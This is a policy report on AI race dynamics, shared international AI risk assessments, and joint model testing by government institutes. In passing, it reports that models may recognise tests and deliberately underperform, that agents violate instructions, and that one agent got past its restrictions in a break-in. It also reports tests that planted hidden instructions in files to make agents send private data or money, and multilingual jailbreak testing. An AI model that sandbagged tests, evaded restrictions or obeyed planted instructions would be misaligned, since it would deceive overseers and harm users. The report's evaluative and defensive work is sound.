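In every row of the table, the race is safest when teams do not know their own strength. Such a team cannot tell whether cutting corners on safety would win the race or only spoil a victory it would have had anyway.

A team that knows only its own capability takes risks when it is weak. The winner is then reckless only if both teams are weak, because a strong team would have beaten a weak one. When both teams can see each other's capability, the winner can be reckless whenever the teams are similar in strength, even if both are strong. Doubling μ from 2 to 4 cuts the danger from two weak teams to a quarter, but the danger from two similar teams only to about half. This is why more information raises the risk in the first two rows.

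The last row shows an exception that Armstrong and colleagues also report. When enmity is low and skill matters little, teams that know each other's strength can be safer than teams that know only their own. A trailing team that doesn't much mind losing will concede if it can see that its rival is even slightly ahead, but a weak team that has to guess will keep cutting corners on safety.

### When the better team can lose

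In that model the team with the higher score always wins, however small its margin. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, drop this assumption and keep nearly everything else. Two states have capabilities between 0 and μ, give up one unit of performance for each unit of safety, and share the same level of enmity. Only the winner can cause a disaster, which hurts both equally. But a lead in performance now improves a state's chance of winning without guaranteeing it:

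chance of winning = 1 / (1 + exp(−*m* × lead))

The number *m* is the decisiveness of the race. A state with a performance lead of 0.1 wins 52 percent of the time when *m* is 1, 65 percent when *m* is 6, and 99 percent when *m* is 50.

When two states are exactly matched, one that gives up a small amount of safety, *h*, raises its chance of winning by about *mh*/4. Winning is worth *es* more to it than losing, so it gains about *mhes*/4 on average. It also loses *h* in the half of races it would have won anyway, an average loss of *h*/2. The gain and loss balance when *s* = 2/(*me*), again capped at 1. With enmity of 0.9, both states choose full safety when *m* is 2, but only 0.37 when *m* is 6 and 0.04 when *m* is 50. As *m* grows without limit, safety falls to zero, which matches Armstrong and colleagues' result for level teams. For unequal states, the same limit gives the *D*/*e* rule.

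In the main example of Emery-Xu and colleagues, with enmity of 0.9 and μ of 1.44, public knowledge of capabilities is safer than private knowledge when *m* is below about 6, and more dangerous above it. When capabilities are public, states that learn they are far apart take fewer risks, while those that learn they are close take more. As *m* falls, closely matched states soon stop cutting corners because they gain little from it. A weak state that doesn't know its rival's capabilities adjusts more slowly and keeps taking risks.

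The two papers therefore disagree only because they make different assumptions about whether slightly better performance guarantees victory. They agree that a state takes more risks once it learns its own capability. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023) summarizes the later result: revealing capabilities reduces risk unless the race is highly rivalrous and cutting corners nearly guarantees a win.

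It is hard to say whether frontier AI falls under the exception, because decisiveness is difficult to measure. Emery-Xu and colleagues expect it to be low while researchers are still looking for a method that works, and to rise as they learn what winning requires. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium needed for an atomic bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons. By 1942, the American government could forecast fairly accurately how long a bomb would take. Jensen and colleagues cite experiments in which the performance of AI models rises predictably with computing power, which suggests high decisiveness. But a government cannot tell from predictable scores on a set of tasks which developer will make the next important discovery.

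Emery-Xu and colleagues use the launch of Sputnik in October 1957 as an example of a close race in which rivals know each other's progress. The American government had given its own satellite program low priority until the Soviet success became public, then launched a satellite four months later. By contrast, South Africa built six nuclear weapons in secret, and its rivals did not start programs in response. These cases fit the model, but the paper chose them to illustrate it, and other differences between satellites and nuclear weapons could explain the outcomes just as well.

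A wide gap may not be safe either. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (2022), a modeling paper by Eoghan Stafford, Trager and Allan Dafoe, finds that a laggard that is only moderately hostile or not very capable avoids a risky technology unless it catches up with the leader. Emery-Xu and colleagues describe related work by Stafford and others in which a wider gap makes the race riskier when enmity is high. A government that publishes proof of a large lead over a bitter rival therefore cannot be sure the rival will give up.

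### Paying a laggard with technology

States in the two race models interact only once, so they cannot use what they learn to enforce a bargain. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022), a preliminary draft, models repeated interaction. In each period, a state can pay for research, which may produce a discovery but may also cause a failure that harms both sides. Discoveries bring immediate benefits, and one of them will be a transformative AI that ends the race, but nobody knows which one.

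The leader can offer to share an older discovery each time it makes a new one if the laggard stops doing its own research. If either side breaks the deal, both return to racing permanently. The leader is then sure to reach transformative AI first if the deal holds, the laggard gets technology without having to develop it, and fewer failures occur because only one state is experimenting.

Whether the bargain holds depends on how far behind the laggard is. In one example with high stakes, both states keep the deal when the laggard is two discoveries behind. If it is only one behind, it would rather try to overtake. If it is three or more behind, the leader has too little to fear and stops sharing. When Stafford and Trager made losing the race a quarter as harmful, the leader would not share at any gap. When the immediate benefits of research are low, a laggard that is far enough behind drops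 out even without an offer.

Money works less well in some of these cases. As the leader pulls ahead, it needs the laggard's restraint less and eventually stops paying. A laggard that expects this will not accept the deal. Shared technology, by contrast, keeps the laggard close enough to resume the race, so its threat to do so remains credible. Stafford and Trager also examine versions in which the laggard can do research in secret or the leader can hide its discoveries. The bargain survives in only some of these versions.

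One historical example is the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which states without nuclear weapons agreed not to build them and gained a right to civilian nuclear technology. Several of those states could have built a bomb within about a decade, which made their demands hard to ignore. One study found that joining the treaty made a weapons program less likely, but that study and others also found that countries receiving civilian nuclear help were more likely to seek weapons. An AI version of the treaty would face the same difficulty, because knowledge that improves an ordinary product may also help the recipient build the system it promised not to build.

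### An experiment on falling behind

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) tested whether people cut corners on safety when they fall behind. The study recruited 471 people online and paired them as competing companies. In each round, both players chose either Safe development, which moved them forward one step, or Unsafe development, which moved them 1.5 steps and paid more immediately. The race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20 percent chance of ending after each further round. The player in front when the race ended won 100 units.

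Unsafe choices also increased the risk that a winner would lose all earnings from the task. For a player who always chose Unsafe, this risk reached 10, 60 or 90 percent, depending on the group. The main analysis covers 2,888 decisions by 338 people in 172 pairs.

People facing a maximum risk of 90 percent were about as careful as those facing 60 percent, with a difference of only 0.03 standard deviations, although the researchers had predicted that the higher risk would make people more careful. A group added later, with a maximum risk of 10 percent, chose Unsafe more often than the other two, by about a third of a standard deviation. People's attitudes to risk, measured beforehand with a choice among gambles, did not predict who would choose Unsafe.

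The opponent's last move mattered more. In the fullest analysis, the odds that a player would switch from Safe to Unsafe were about 1.8 times as high if the opponent had just chosen Unsafe. The effect of falling behind, which gives the paper its title, is less certain. When both players had just chosen Safe, a player's odds of choosing Unsafe were about a quarter lower for each step of lead, but this result was barely statistically significant (*p* = 0.048). It was not significant when the researchers left out players' first-round choices, and in a simpler analysis leaders were slightly more likely to choose Unsafe. Both findings come from unplanned analyses, and neither proves that one player's move caused the other's.

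The experiment's main limit for the debate over openness is that every player could see the opponent's position and last move, so it cannot show whether hiding that information would have made people play more safely. It does suggest that seeing a rival take risks may matter at least as much as seeing how far ahead the rival is. If so, credible evidence that a rival is being careful could help even in a close race.

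### Uncertainty and the case for a pause

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models when two states would choose to pause work on superintelligence, AI that greatly exceeds human performance in nearly every economically relevant field. The paper has not been peer reviewed, and two of its authors are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which has called for a ban on such work. In the model, a state either pauses, which makes its AI safe, or races, which gives it a boost but carries a 15 percent risk of catastrophe if it wins. The loss from that catastrophe, *C*, can be larger than the value of the prize, which is 1.

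The model also contains a measure of uncertainty, σ. Roussel and colleagues interpret it as doubt about whether anyone can build superintelligence, and find that more of it widens the range in which a pause is stable. Their formulas show by how much. For evenly matched states in a winner-take-all race:

| Uncertainty (σ) | Lowest cost at which a mutual pause is stable | Cost above which both pause whatever the other does |
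|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| 0.2 | 0.8 | 2.2 |

When the cost of a catastrophe lies between the two values, the states face an assurance problem, and the result depends on whether they trust each other enough to pass the threshold in Kydd's model. A capability gap makes a pause harder to maintain. If one state leads by 0.3 and σ is 0.1, the leader would pause whatever the cost of a catastrophe, but the trailing state would race unless that cost exceeded about 3.9.

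Interpreting σ as doubt about feasibility is questionable, because one of the two states always wins in this model, even after both pause, so superintelligence never proves impossible. Mathematically, σ has the same effect as low decisiveness in the model of Emery-Xu and colleagues, since it makes a sprint less likely to succeed. The "pause" is also closer to a slow, careful race than to a ban. The result still supports the idea that states take fewer risks when speed does not guarantee victory.

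Roussel and colleagues conjecture that uncertainty about who is ahead would also make a pause easier, and cite Armstrong and colleagues in support. But their model does not test this, and Emery-Xu and colleagues found that knowing a rival's strength was safer when speed poorly predicted who would win.

### False reports and many competitors

In the two race models, whatever becomes public about capabilities is true, but real governments can exaggerate or conceal their capabilities. In 1957 Nikita Khrushchev boasted that Soviet factories were "turning out missiles like sausages", hoping to persuade the United States that it was too far behind to compete. The US Air Force already believed that the Soviet Union was well ahead. The Americans built faster instead of conceding. By 1961, when they learned the truth, they had 40 intercontinental missiles and the Soviet Union had 4.

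Emery-Xu and colleagues treat this case as a race under private information and suggest that credible Soviet disclosure might have prevented it. The case also shows that a false claim can be worse than silence, because the Soviet Union had no lead but still faced the arms buildup that a real one might have provoked.

Most of these models also have only two competitors, while several companies in each leading country are now racing. Armstrong and colleagues' model allows more. With enmity of 1, μ of 2 and public information, going from two teams to five raises the chance of disaster from 42 to 67 percent, because someone is more likely to be close behind the leader. Emery-Xu and colleagues find that a race between two states becomes more dangerous if the loser's system can also cause a disaster, because each state then bears less of the consequences of its own carelessness. Frontier AI resembles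 this case, since companies that come second still release their models.

### News of capabilities and news of hazards

All of this concerns news of capabilities, meaning how good a rival's AI is or how soon it will improve. News of hazards concerns how a system can fail, how likely the failure is and how much harm it would do. In the basic race models, every competitor already knows exactly how much risk it is taking, so there is no hazard left to discover.

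A small change to the first model shows why the distinction matters. Suppose both teams learn that a disaster would leave them with a loss of *L* instead of with nothing. The same comparison between conceding and overtaking then gives the leader a safety level of *D*(1 + *L*)/*e*. With a lead of 0.3, raising *L* from 0 to 1 increases safety from 0.5 to full safety when enmity is 0.6, and from 0.3 to 0.6 when enmity is 1. Emery-Xu and colleagues prove more generally that a larger average loss from disaster never makes the race less safe, whatever states know about each other's capabilities. In the model of Roussel and colleagues, a larger perceived loss can turn a race into a pause.

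This makes news about hazards the safer kind of information to share, but it has to reach both sides. Emery-Xu and colleagues find that a state that fears disaster still lowers its safety to keep up with a rival that doesn't. A warning that only one government believes will lose some of its effect. News that a danger is smaller than people thought can also encourage both sides to take more risks.

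News of a danger and news of a rival's progress often arrive together. If state A tells state B about the break-in at the health agency, B learns about a failure that its own developers may need to prevent, but it also learns how capable A's agents are. A leaked test report could also reveal both. State A can reveal less about its capabilities by describing how the agent got past its restrictions and what stopped it, while leaving out the model's size, test scores and next release date. But B may need some of those details to judge whether the warning is true.

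## Shared scientific assessments of AI risk

A warning can make an AI race safer, but only if both sides believe it. Governments have good reason to doubt a warning from a rival, or from a company with a product to sell. Assessment bodies exist to reduce that doubt. Experts from many countries read the published research on a question and write down together what it shows, how sure they are and where researchers disagree. Their value is that rival governments can then argue from the same account. A well-staffed ministry could find most of the same evidence itself, since these bodies run no experiments and rarely see secret information.

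*Knowledge Systems for Sustainable Development* (Cash et al., 2003) examines why some scientific advice influences decisions while equally sound advice does not. It concludes that users must find the advice credible, relevant and legitimate. Advice is credible if the evidence and reasoning meet scientific standards. It is relevant ("salient", in the paper) if it answers a question that decision makers face, at the time they face it. It is legitimate if the people it affects think the process was fair and took their interests seriously. Audiences can judge the same report differently, so officials in Beijing may distrust a report that officials in London consider legitimate. The paper also finds that improving one quality often damages another. For example, adding government officials to a scientific panel may make it more legitimate but less credible.

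### The climate panel

Two UN agencies founded the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) in 1988. For each report, its member governments first agree on an outline. Governments and observer organizations then nominate authors, and a bureau of scientists elected by the governments selects from the nominees based on expertise and regional balance. The authors write a draft, take comments from outside experts, and send a revised draft to both experts and governments for comment. The authors must respond to every comment, and review editors check that they do. For the 2021 volume on physical science, 234 authors responded to more than 78,000 comments.

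Government delegates then meet for a week or two and go through the summary for policymakers line by line. They work by consensus, so a few determined governments can delay a sentence. The authors also attend and can refuse any wording that the underlying chapters do not support. Governments accept those chapters as a whole, without editing them.

This procedure produces sentences that governments cannot easily disown. At the November 1995 session in Madrid, the scientists proposed to write that people had an "appreciable" influence on the climate. Saudi Arabia and Kuwait, both oil exporters, objected, and after long argument the delegates settled on "discernible", a weaker word that both countries accepted. In Quek's terms, approval ties a government's hands a little, because others can quote the sentence back to it.

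When delegates met in Berlin in 2014, any passage that made one government uncomfortable was at risk of being removed. They took out charts that grouped countries' emissions by income, because the grouping could have affected which countries had to cut the most. Robert Stavins, an economist who had helped lead the chapter on international cooperation, wrote afterwards that they had also deleted almost three quarters of the summary's text on that subject.

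Approval is also slow. Governments asked for a report on 1.5 degrees of warming in December 2015 and approved its summary in October 2018. The 2021 volume closed to new papers about six months before its approval session ended.

A government that has approved a summary may still resist its implications. Two months after the 1.5-degree session, the United States, Russia, Saudi Arabia and Kuwait refused to let a UN climate conference "welcome" the report. In January 2026, the US government announced that it was leaving the panel. Approval makes it harder for a government to deny the science in a text, but it doesn't commit the government to a policy or bind its successors.

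### The International AI Safety Report

Governments nominate experts for the *International AI Safety Report*, as they do for the climate panel, but they do not approve the report. Governments at the 2023 AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in England asked for a shared account of what advanced AI can do and what risks it brings. An interim version appeared in May 2024, and the UK government published the first full edition in January 2025, shortly before the AI summit in Paris. A short update on new capabilities followed in October 2025 and another on safeguards in November, and the second edition came out in February 2026.

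Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist at the Université de Montréal, chairs the project and leads a writing team of more than 30 people. The UK AI Security Institute and Mila, a research institute in Montreal, provide its secretariat. Bengio and colleagues describe a process in which outside specialists comment on early drafts, and a combined draft then goes to a panel of government nominees, a group of senior researchers, and reviewers from companies and civil society. The nominees give only technical feedback. The writers have full discretion over the text. It recommends no policies, and no state has to endorse it.

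In this report, a state "backs" an edition by nominating an adviser. Thirty countries, including the United States and China, did so for the first edition, as did the UN, the EU and the OECD. For the second edition, Bengio and colleagues counted 29 countries and the same three organizations. China nominated someone again, but the United States did not. Researchers at Stanford, Princeton and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology still wrote or advised on the text, but a Chinese official can no longer point out that Washington had its own adviser on the panel.

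The 18 industry reviewers of the 2026 edition included the American developers Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, but no Chinese developer. Companies also supplied some of the most important evidence. Bengio and colleagues report that several developers added safeguards to new models in 2025 because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons. They also cite companies' security analyses as evidence that criminals and state-linked groups use AI in cyberattacks. In both cases, the developer ran the test or kept the logs and decided what to publish. The report's writers can compare such claims with other research but cannot demand the records behind them.

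The second edition is narrower than the first. It focuses on "emerging risks" at the frontier of AI capabilities and leaves out bias, environmental effects, privacy and copyright, partly to avoid repeating the work of the new UN panel. This makes it more useful to a ministry worried about cyberattacks or loss of control, but probably less useful to governments with other priorities. India's technology minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, ties AI safety in the Global South to inclusion in his foreword and asks for fair access to computing power and data.

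### The UN panel and the Global Dialogue

In September 2024, UN members decided to create a scientific panel on AI and a regular meeting where governments would discuss the technology. Agreeing on the rules took most of another year. The United Nations' *AI Panel and Dialogue* lists a first consultation in January 2025 and a fifth reading of the draft in May. The General Assembly adopted the resolution on August 26.

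The UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025) gives the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI 40 members, who serve for three years in a personal capacity. They review existing research and produce one report a year, plus shorter briefs when they see a need, but do not prescribe policy. At most two members may share a nationality or an affiliation, UN employees cannot serve, and candidates must disclose financial, professional and personal conflicts of interest. The mandate excludes military AI, where rival governments probably have the most reason to distrust each other.

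No country forced a vote on the resolution on the AI panel. According to the United Nations' *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation*, the United States demanded a vote that day on a different text, about cooperation with a group of former Soviet states, and was the only country to oppose it. The United States could also have demanded a vote on the AI panel but chose not to.

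On February 12, 2026, at the request of the United States, the UN General Assembly voted on the 40 people the Secretary-General had proposed for its artificial intelligence panel. The United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members* gives the result as 117 in favor and 2 against (the United States and Paraguay), with Tunisia and Ukraine abstaining. The other 72 of the UN's 193 members did not vote. The Republic reported that American allies in Europe and Asia voted in favor.

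The American delegate objected that the panel and the Dialogue went far beyond the UN's authority and expertise. In her view, the UN should work on peace, human rights and humanitarian aid, and should not try to regulate or hold back a strategic technology. According to the Inquirer, she also said the United States would not cede authority over AI to bodies that authoritarian governments might influence, and she objected to the "nontransparent" selection of members.

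The complaint about regulation doesn't fit the panel's mandate, since the panel can neither make rules nor recommend them. The complaint about selection is stronger. In *Statement by the Secretary-General upon the appointment of the members*, UN Secretary-General Guterres said three UN bodies had reviewed more than 2,600 candidates. But he ultimately chose which names to propose, and the Assembly voted on all 40 together. Ukraine supports the panel but abstained because of one nominee, a Russian expert who, its delegate said, had close links to Russian institutions, including a state-owned bank.

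Supporters had different reasons for wanting the panel. Uruguay, speaking for the Group of 77 (a large bloc of developing countries) and China, wanted developing countries to have a fair part in shaping AI governance. China's delegate asked the panel to treat capacity-building (help for countries with less expertise and infrastructure) as a core issue. The EU stressed scientific independence. Britain's delegate asked the panel's members to publish rules for writing reports, using evidence and handling disagreement. The delegate said the panel's legitimacy would depend on trust in its independence and rigor.

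The case for universal membership rests partly on how many countries have been absent from other AI governance initiatives. *The Global South deserves a say in AI governance* (2026), a commentary published by the Chinese state outlet ECNS, cites a UN assessment that 118 member states belonged to none of seven major initiatives. A government that had no part in writing a warning about AI may see it as an excuse for other countries to hold back its development.

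The panel published its first findings, the United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026), on July 1, less than five months after the vote. The panel's members claim a "broad consensus" but don't expect any of them to endorse every point. The report covers topics including jobs, education, child safety and cyberattacks, but its comments on evidence matter most for trust between states. The members write that developers largely design the tests of their own models, and that government experts mainly receive the results developers choose to share. They contrast this with medicines and aircraft, for which independent testing is standard.

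They also describe an "evidence dilemma", which Bengio and colleagues raised five months earlier. Governments that act before the evidence is clear may entrench measures that do not work, but if they wait, it may be too late to prevent the harm. A panel cannot remove this dilemma, but it can tell governments which of their disagreements come from missing evidence and which come from different priorities.

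The Global Dialogue on AI Governance first met in Geneva on July 6 and 7, 2026, and received the panel's report. Each yearly session lasts no more than two days and brings governments together with companies, researchers and civil society. Its two co-chairs, one from a developed and one from a developing country, write a summary under their own names, so governments do not have to negotiate a text. Only the co-chairs of the second session, in New York in 2027, have to consult governments on "common understandings". Until then, no government has to say which of the panel's findings it accepts. The panel's first comprehensive report is also due in 2027 (United Nations, 2026).

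### The World Internet Conference report

The World Internet Conference, a Beijing-based organization that holds a yearly summit in Wuzhen, published the newest assessment, *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2026), in November 2026. Zeng Yi, of Renmin University and the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance, and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, of the University of Cambridge, led the assessment. The UN panel and Bengio's team mainly assess the technology and its risks, while this report also assesses how ready 24 countries are to deal with those risks.

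The assessment divides readiness into six dimensions: institutions, technical safety, verification, monitoring and response, accountability, and international coordination. These contain 22 indicators, which are based on 130 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a country has an official channel for reporting AI incidents. The answers put each country in one of five tiers on each indicator. Countries in the top two tiers count as having "relatively stable arrangements".

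| Indicator (shortened) | Countries with relatively stable arrangements, of 24 |
|---|---|
| Setting and updating standards | 16 |
| Monitoring signs of risk | 16 |
| Taking part in international mechanisms | 14 |
| Safety research and risk modeling | 11 |
| Disclosure and transparency reports | 10 |
| Cross-border notification and joint exercises | 7 |
| Reporting incidents and sharing near misses | 6 |
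| Controls on deployment | 5 |

Fewer than 30 percent of the countries in the Wuzhen report have stable arrangements for reporting incidents, and fewer than 30 percent have them for warning other countries, although more than half take part in international mechanisms. This fits what Schwab and colleagues found about incident duties, but the Wuzhen report also covers the United States and China.

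All of this comes from public documents such as laws, official announcements and membership lists, and the researchers recorded "no" when they found nothing. A government that reports incidents through a confidential channel would therefore look the same as one that reports none. For questions about implementation, the researchers required records of enforcement, responses or exercises, so a newly adopted rule was not enough. Other indicators are easier to satisfy on paper. A country reaches the second-highest tier for standards if it has a national AI standard, takes part in the main international standards committee and has published a work plan. The national standard may be a copy of an international one, which may help explain why countries score so well on standards.

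The percentages do not describe the whole world. Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh chose the countries partly because information about them was available, and 13 of the 24 are rich while only three belong to the two lower income groups. EU law counts separately for France, Germany and Italy, so one regulation can improve three results. The study stopped collecting evidence on August 31, 2026, so it misses the American guidance on control incidents published that October. It also leaves out military AI.

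### Several assessments or one

Governments now have three international assessments of AI risk. Agreement between separate groups of experts should carry more weight than one group's opinion. Suppose a government thinks there is a 50 percent chance that a danger is real. The government expects a panel to warn of the danger 90 percent of the time if the danger is real, and 30 percent of the time if it is not. One warning should raise the government's estimate to 75 percent, and a second, from a panel that worked independently, should raise it to 90 percent. But if the second panel has the same people reading the same papers, its warning should hardly change the estimate.

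The three AI assessments are only partly independent because some of the same people work on them. Bengio chairs the *International AI Safety Report* and co-chairs the UN panel, where two of his senior advisers, Teresa Ludermir and Bernhard Schölkopf, are also members. Zeng was China's nominee to the advisory panel for the report's 2025 edition. Malcolm Murray, of the French organization SaferAI, led a chapter of the 2026 edition and contributed to the Wuzhen report. These overlaps help the groups use the same terms and avoid needless contradictions. They also mean that when all three describe safety testing as inadequate, a skeptical official should not count this as three independent findings.

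The Wuzhen report is valuable mainly because its sponsors differ from those of the other reports. Its contributors include Alibaba, Baidu, Huawei and Tencent but no American developer, the reverse of Bengio's list of industry reviewers. A conclusion shared by these two groups is harder to dismiss as serving one country's companies. But the report's setting makes it easy to dismiss, at least in Washington. Global Times' *China champions open AI co-op at Wuzhen Summit* (2026) reported that Premier Li Qiang opened the summit with a warning against a "digital iron curtain". Four months earlier, Zeng's *China's AI initiative focuses on openness, risk management* (2026) had praised China's approach to AI governance and its founding of a new intergovernmental AI organization in Shanghai. American officials who object to authoritarian influence at the UN are unlikely to find a report from a Chinese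 host more legitimate.

Competition between assessments does harm if governments choose whichever one requires the least of them. The three assessments differ more in emphasis than in fact. In the Wuzhen report, Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh rank crime, false information and damage to critical systems as the most pressing concerns, and write that the conditions that could trigger a catastrophe are still poorly understood. The UN panel puts more weight on loss of control. Its members write that there is no scientific guarantee that AI agents will follow instructions, and that cases of agents violating them are accumulating. A government that wants to postpone costly precautions could cite the Wuzhen ranking, even though that report also recommends testing before release wherever harm would be hard to reverse.

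Having a variety of assessments probably helps for now, because no single body has the trust of both Washington and Beijing. The Chinese government has taken part in or supported all three efforts, while the American government opposed the UN panel and nominated nobody for the latest edition of Bengio's report. For a single official assessment, the two governments would first have to agree on its authors. As a smaller step, the three groups could publish a joint list of findings they agree on, with the evidence for each. Governments could then see which conclusions do not depend on who paid for the report.

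### Yearly reports and monthly models

Developers release new frontier models every few weeks, so a yearly report will always describe some that they have already replaced. In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues wrote that agents could reliably complete some programming tasks that take a person about half an hour. The United Nations report cites a study in which the length of such tasks doubled every four to seven months. At that rate, half an hour would grow to between 1.6 and 4 hours by the next yearly edition. Line-by-line approval would make the text even more out of date. During a six-month delay, as for the 2021 climate volume, task length would grow by a further factor of 1.8 to 2.8.

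Test scores also become less informative as models improve. On FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems, the best result rose from 19 percent in January 2025 to 88 percent in 2026. Once models answer nearly every question correctly, a test can no longer distinguish the more capable ones. The UN panel adds that some models may recognize tests and could deliberately do worse on them, so an assessment that accurately reports published scores might still understate a danger.

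Other findings last longer because they do not change with each new model. These include the concentration of computing power in two countries, the lack of reliable ways to control autonomous agents, and the weakness of incident reporting. A yearly report can establish these, and the UN panel's briefs and the updates to Bengio's report can correct the parts that go out of date fastest. None of these bodies is suited to warning governments about a particular model. Testing institutes can do that much faster, as the British and American assessment of Kimi K3 showed.

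## How government testing institutes share methods, results and access

A testing institute needs access to a model to examine it, and other governments need a reason to rely on its results. Nine countries and the European Union work on shared methods through the Network. Institutes share results and access to unreleased models mostly through a few bilateral arrangements, chiefly between the United Kingdom and the United States, and these arrangements depend on the developers' consent.

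### From Seoul to San Diego

At the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, ten countries and the EU signed a statement of intent to cooperate on the science of AI safety. The UK AI Security Institute's *Fourth progress report* (2024) had already announced the institute's partnership with its Canadian counterpart and the public release of Inspect, its software for running tests.

The US government launched the Network in San Francisco that November. *U.S. Department of Commerce & U.S. Department of State Launch*, a fact sheet from NIST, which houses the American institute, lists a joint mission statement, a statement on risk assessment and more than $11 million for research on AI-generated content. Members also promised to share research, test results, ways of interpreting tests and software "as appropriate". Thurnherr (2025) points out in *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share* that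 the British and American institutes had the most to share because the leading developers outside China were in their jurisdictions.

The Network's members are Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. China is not a member, so the Network includes only one of the two countries that produce most frontier models. The planned US-China exchange on testing practice is separate from the Network. India is not a member either, although members have tested models in Telugu and Hindi.

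In 2025 Britain and the United States both dropped the word "safety" from their institutes' names, and the Network did the same at a meeting in San Diego that December. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* announced the new name and Britain's new role as coordinator, and presented trust in AI as a condition for its wider use. The American account, NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026), is more competitive. It gives "counter authoritarian influence" as one aim of American participation and includes a promise to "advocate for U.S. interests" in the Network.

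### Three joint tests

Members have published three joint testing exercises, all meant to improve methods rather than to decide whether a model was safe.

| Exercise | Led by | Models | Material |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot, November 2024 | United States, United Kingdom, Singapore | Llama 3.1 405B | School mathematics, reading comprehension, general questions in 14 languages |
| Languages, February 2025 | Singapore, with Japan and the United Kingdom | Mistral Large, Gemma 2 | Harmful requests in ten languages, hacking tasks |
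| Agents, July 2025 | Singapore (fraud and data leaks), United Kingdom (hacking) | Unnamed, two in each part | Tasks in nine languages, hacking puzzles |

In a pilot, institutes from Singapore, Britain and the United States tested the same open-weight Meta model and got different scores. On the mathematics problems, Singapore initially measured 89.9 percent correct answers, Britain 94.8 percent and the United States 96.4 percent (International Network of AI Safety Institutes, 2024). All three had given the model eight worked examples and told it to reason step by step, and Singapore and the United States had used the same eight examples.

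The teams exchanged code and output logs and read the transcripts together. They traced the gap to how their software extracted the final answer from the model's text and to different limits on reply length. If the limit cuts off a reply before its last line, the model gets no credit for correct reasoning. After the fix, Singapore's score rose to 96.2.

The institutes got different reading comprehension scores because they ran the test differently. The model scored 73.3 in the British test, 77.5 in Singapore's and 82.7 in the American one, on a scale that gives partial credit for incomplete answers. The American institute had told the model to reason before answering and had spent longer refining its instructions. Its score was closer to what the model could do with help, while the British score was closer to what the model did without help.

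A government that receives only a score cannot tell whether the model is weak, the software is faulty or the testers made little effort. The three institutes could find out because they shared their logs with one another. This was easy because the test covered school mathematics. Logs from a test of weapons knowledge might contain instructions that no institute would want to share.

*Multilingual Joint Testing Exercise* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes how members translated more than 6,000 prompts from English. The prompts covered privacy, intellectual property, violent and non-violent crime, and jailbreaks, which are attempts to talk a model out of its safeguards. Singapore ran the tests for all ten languages, and speakers at each institute judged the replies. *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources, 2025)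 lists Japan and the United Kingdom as leaders alongside Singapore.

Reviewers found 85.1 percent of one model's replies acceptable and 73.7 percent of the other's. Vij and colleagues do not say which score belongs to which model. Safeguards were usually slightly weaker in other languages than in English, by at most about 10 to 15 percent. They were weakest against jailbreaks, where the share of acceptable replies fell to about half in Japanese, Korean and Kiswahili for at least one model. However, both models protected privacy less well in English than in some other languages.

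The institutes also had a third AI model judge the replies, because human reviewers are slow and expensive. Its verdicts differed from the human reviewers' by more than 5 percent in six languages, and by 18.9 percent in Japanese. The disagreements most often arose when the tested model opened with a warning but then gave harmful information, and the AI judge accepted the reply because of the warning. For example, when a user asked about running a DNA test on another person's hair, one model explained what the test required and advised consulting a lawyer. The AI judge accepted this reply, but the human reviewer rejected it because its detail seemed to encourage the user.

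Even after the prompts were translated, member states could differ on what counted as harm, because a reply that broke the law in one could be legal in another. One copyright prompt concerned T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land*, and the Canadian reviewers pointed out that the poem's copyright had expired in Canada in 2016.

A separate part of the exercise dealt with hacking. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* reports testing only one model, Mistral Large, with more than 130,000 prompts and 40 agent tasks.

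The last exercise moved from testing models' text to testing agents' actions. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that two agents each received 156 tasks per language, with simulated tools such as email and banking. Some tasks were openly criminal. Others were harmless, but a file the agent had to read contained a hidden instruction to send private data or money to a stranger. A third group was vague enough that a careless agent could make a dangerous mistake, such as emailing someone else with the same name as the intended recipient.

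The larger model passed 46 percent of tasks on average and the smaller one 23 percent. Both did much worse than the chat models in the language exercise, though the models and tasks differed. These low pass rates overstate the danger, because an agent also failed if it refused a harmless task or could not operate its tools. In English, agents failed to carry out about 30 percent of the harmless tasks.

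Two AI judges were worse at judging agents than the single judge had been at judging chat. One disagreed with human reviewers in 15 to 36 percent of cases, depending on the language, and the other in 23 to 41 percent. Disagreement was highest in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. The output of a few agents also included remarks that they seemed to be in a simulation, so they might have behaved differently with real accounts.

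For the hacking part, Britain, Australia and the European AI Office ran two open models on two sets of puzzles, with ten attempts at each puzzle. They varied one setting at a time to see which affected the score. The choice of puzzle set had the largest effect, while rewording the agents' instructions or removing a tool made no significant difference. One model used up its allowance of 2.5 million tokens (the pieces of text a model reads and writes) in 81 percent of its failures on the harder set. Doubling the allowance hardly helped, which suggests that the model was using tokens unproductively and that institutes with small budgets could test such models more cheaply.

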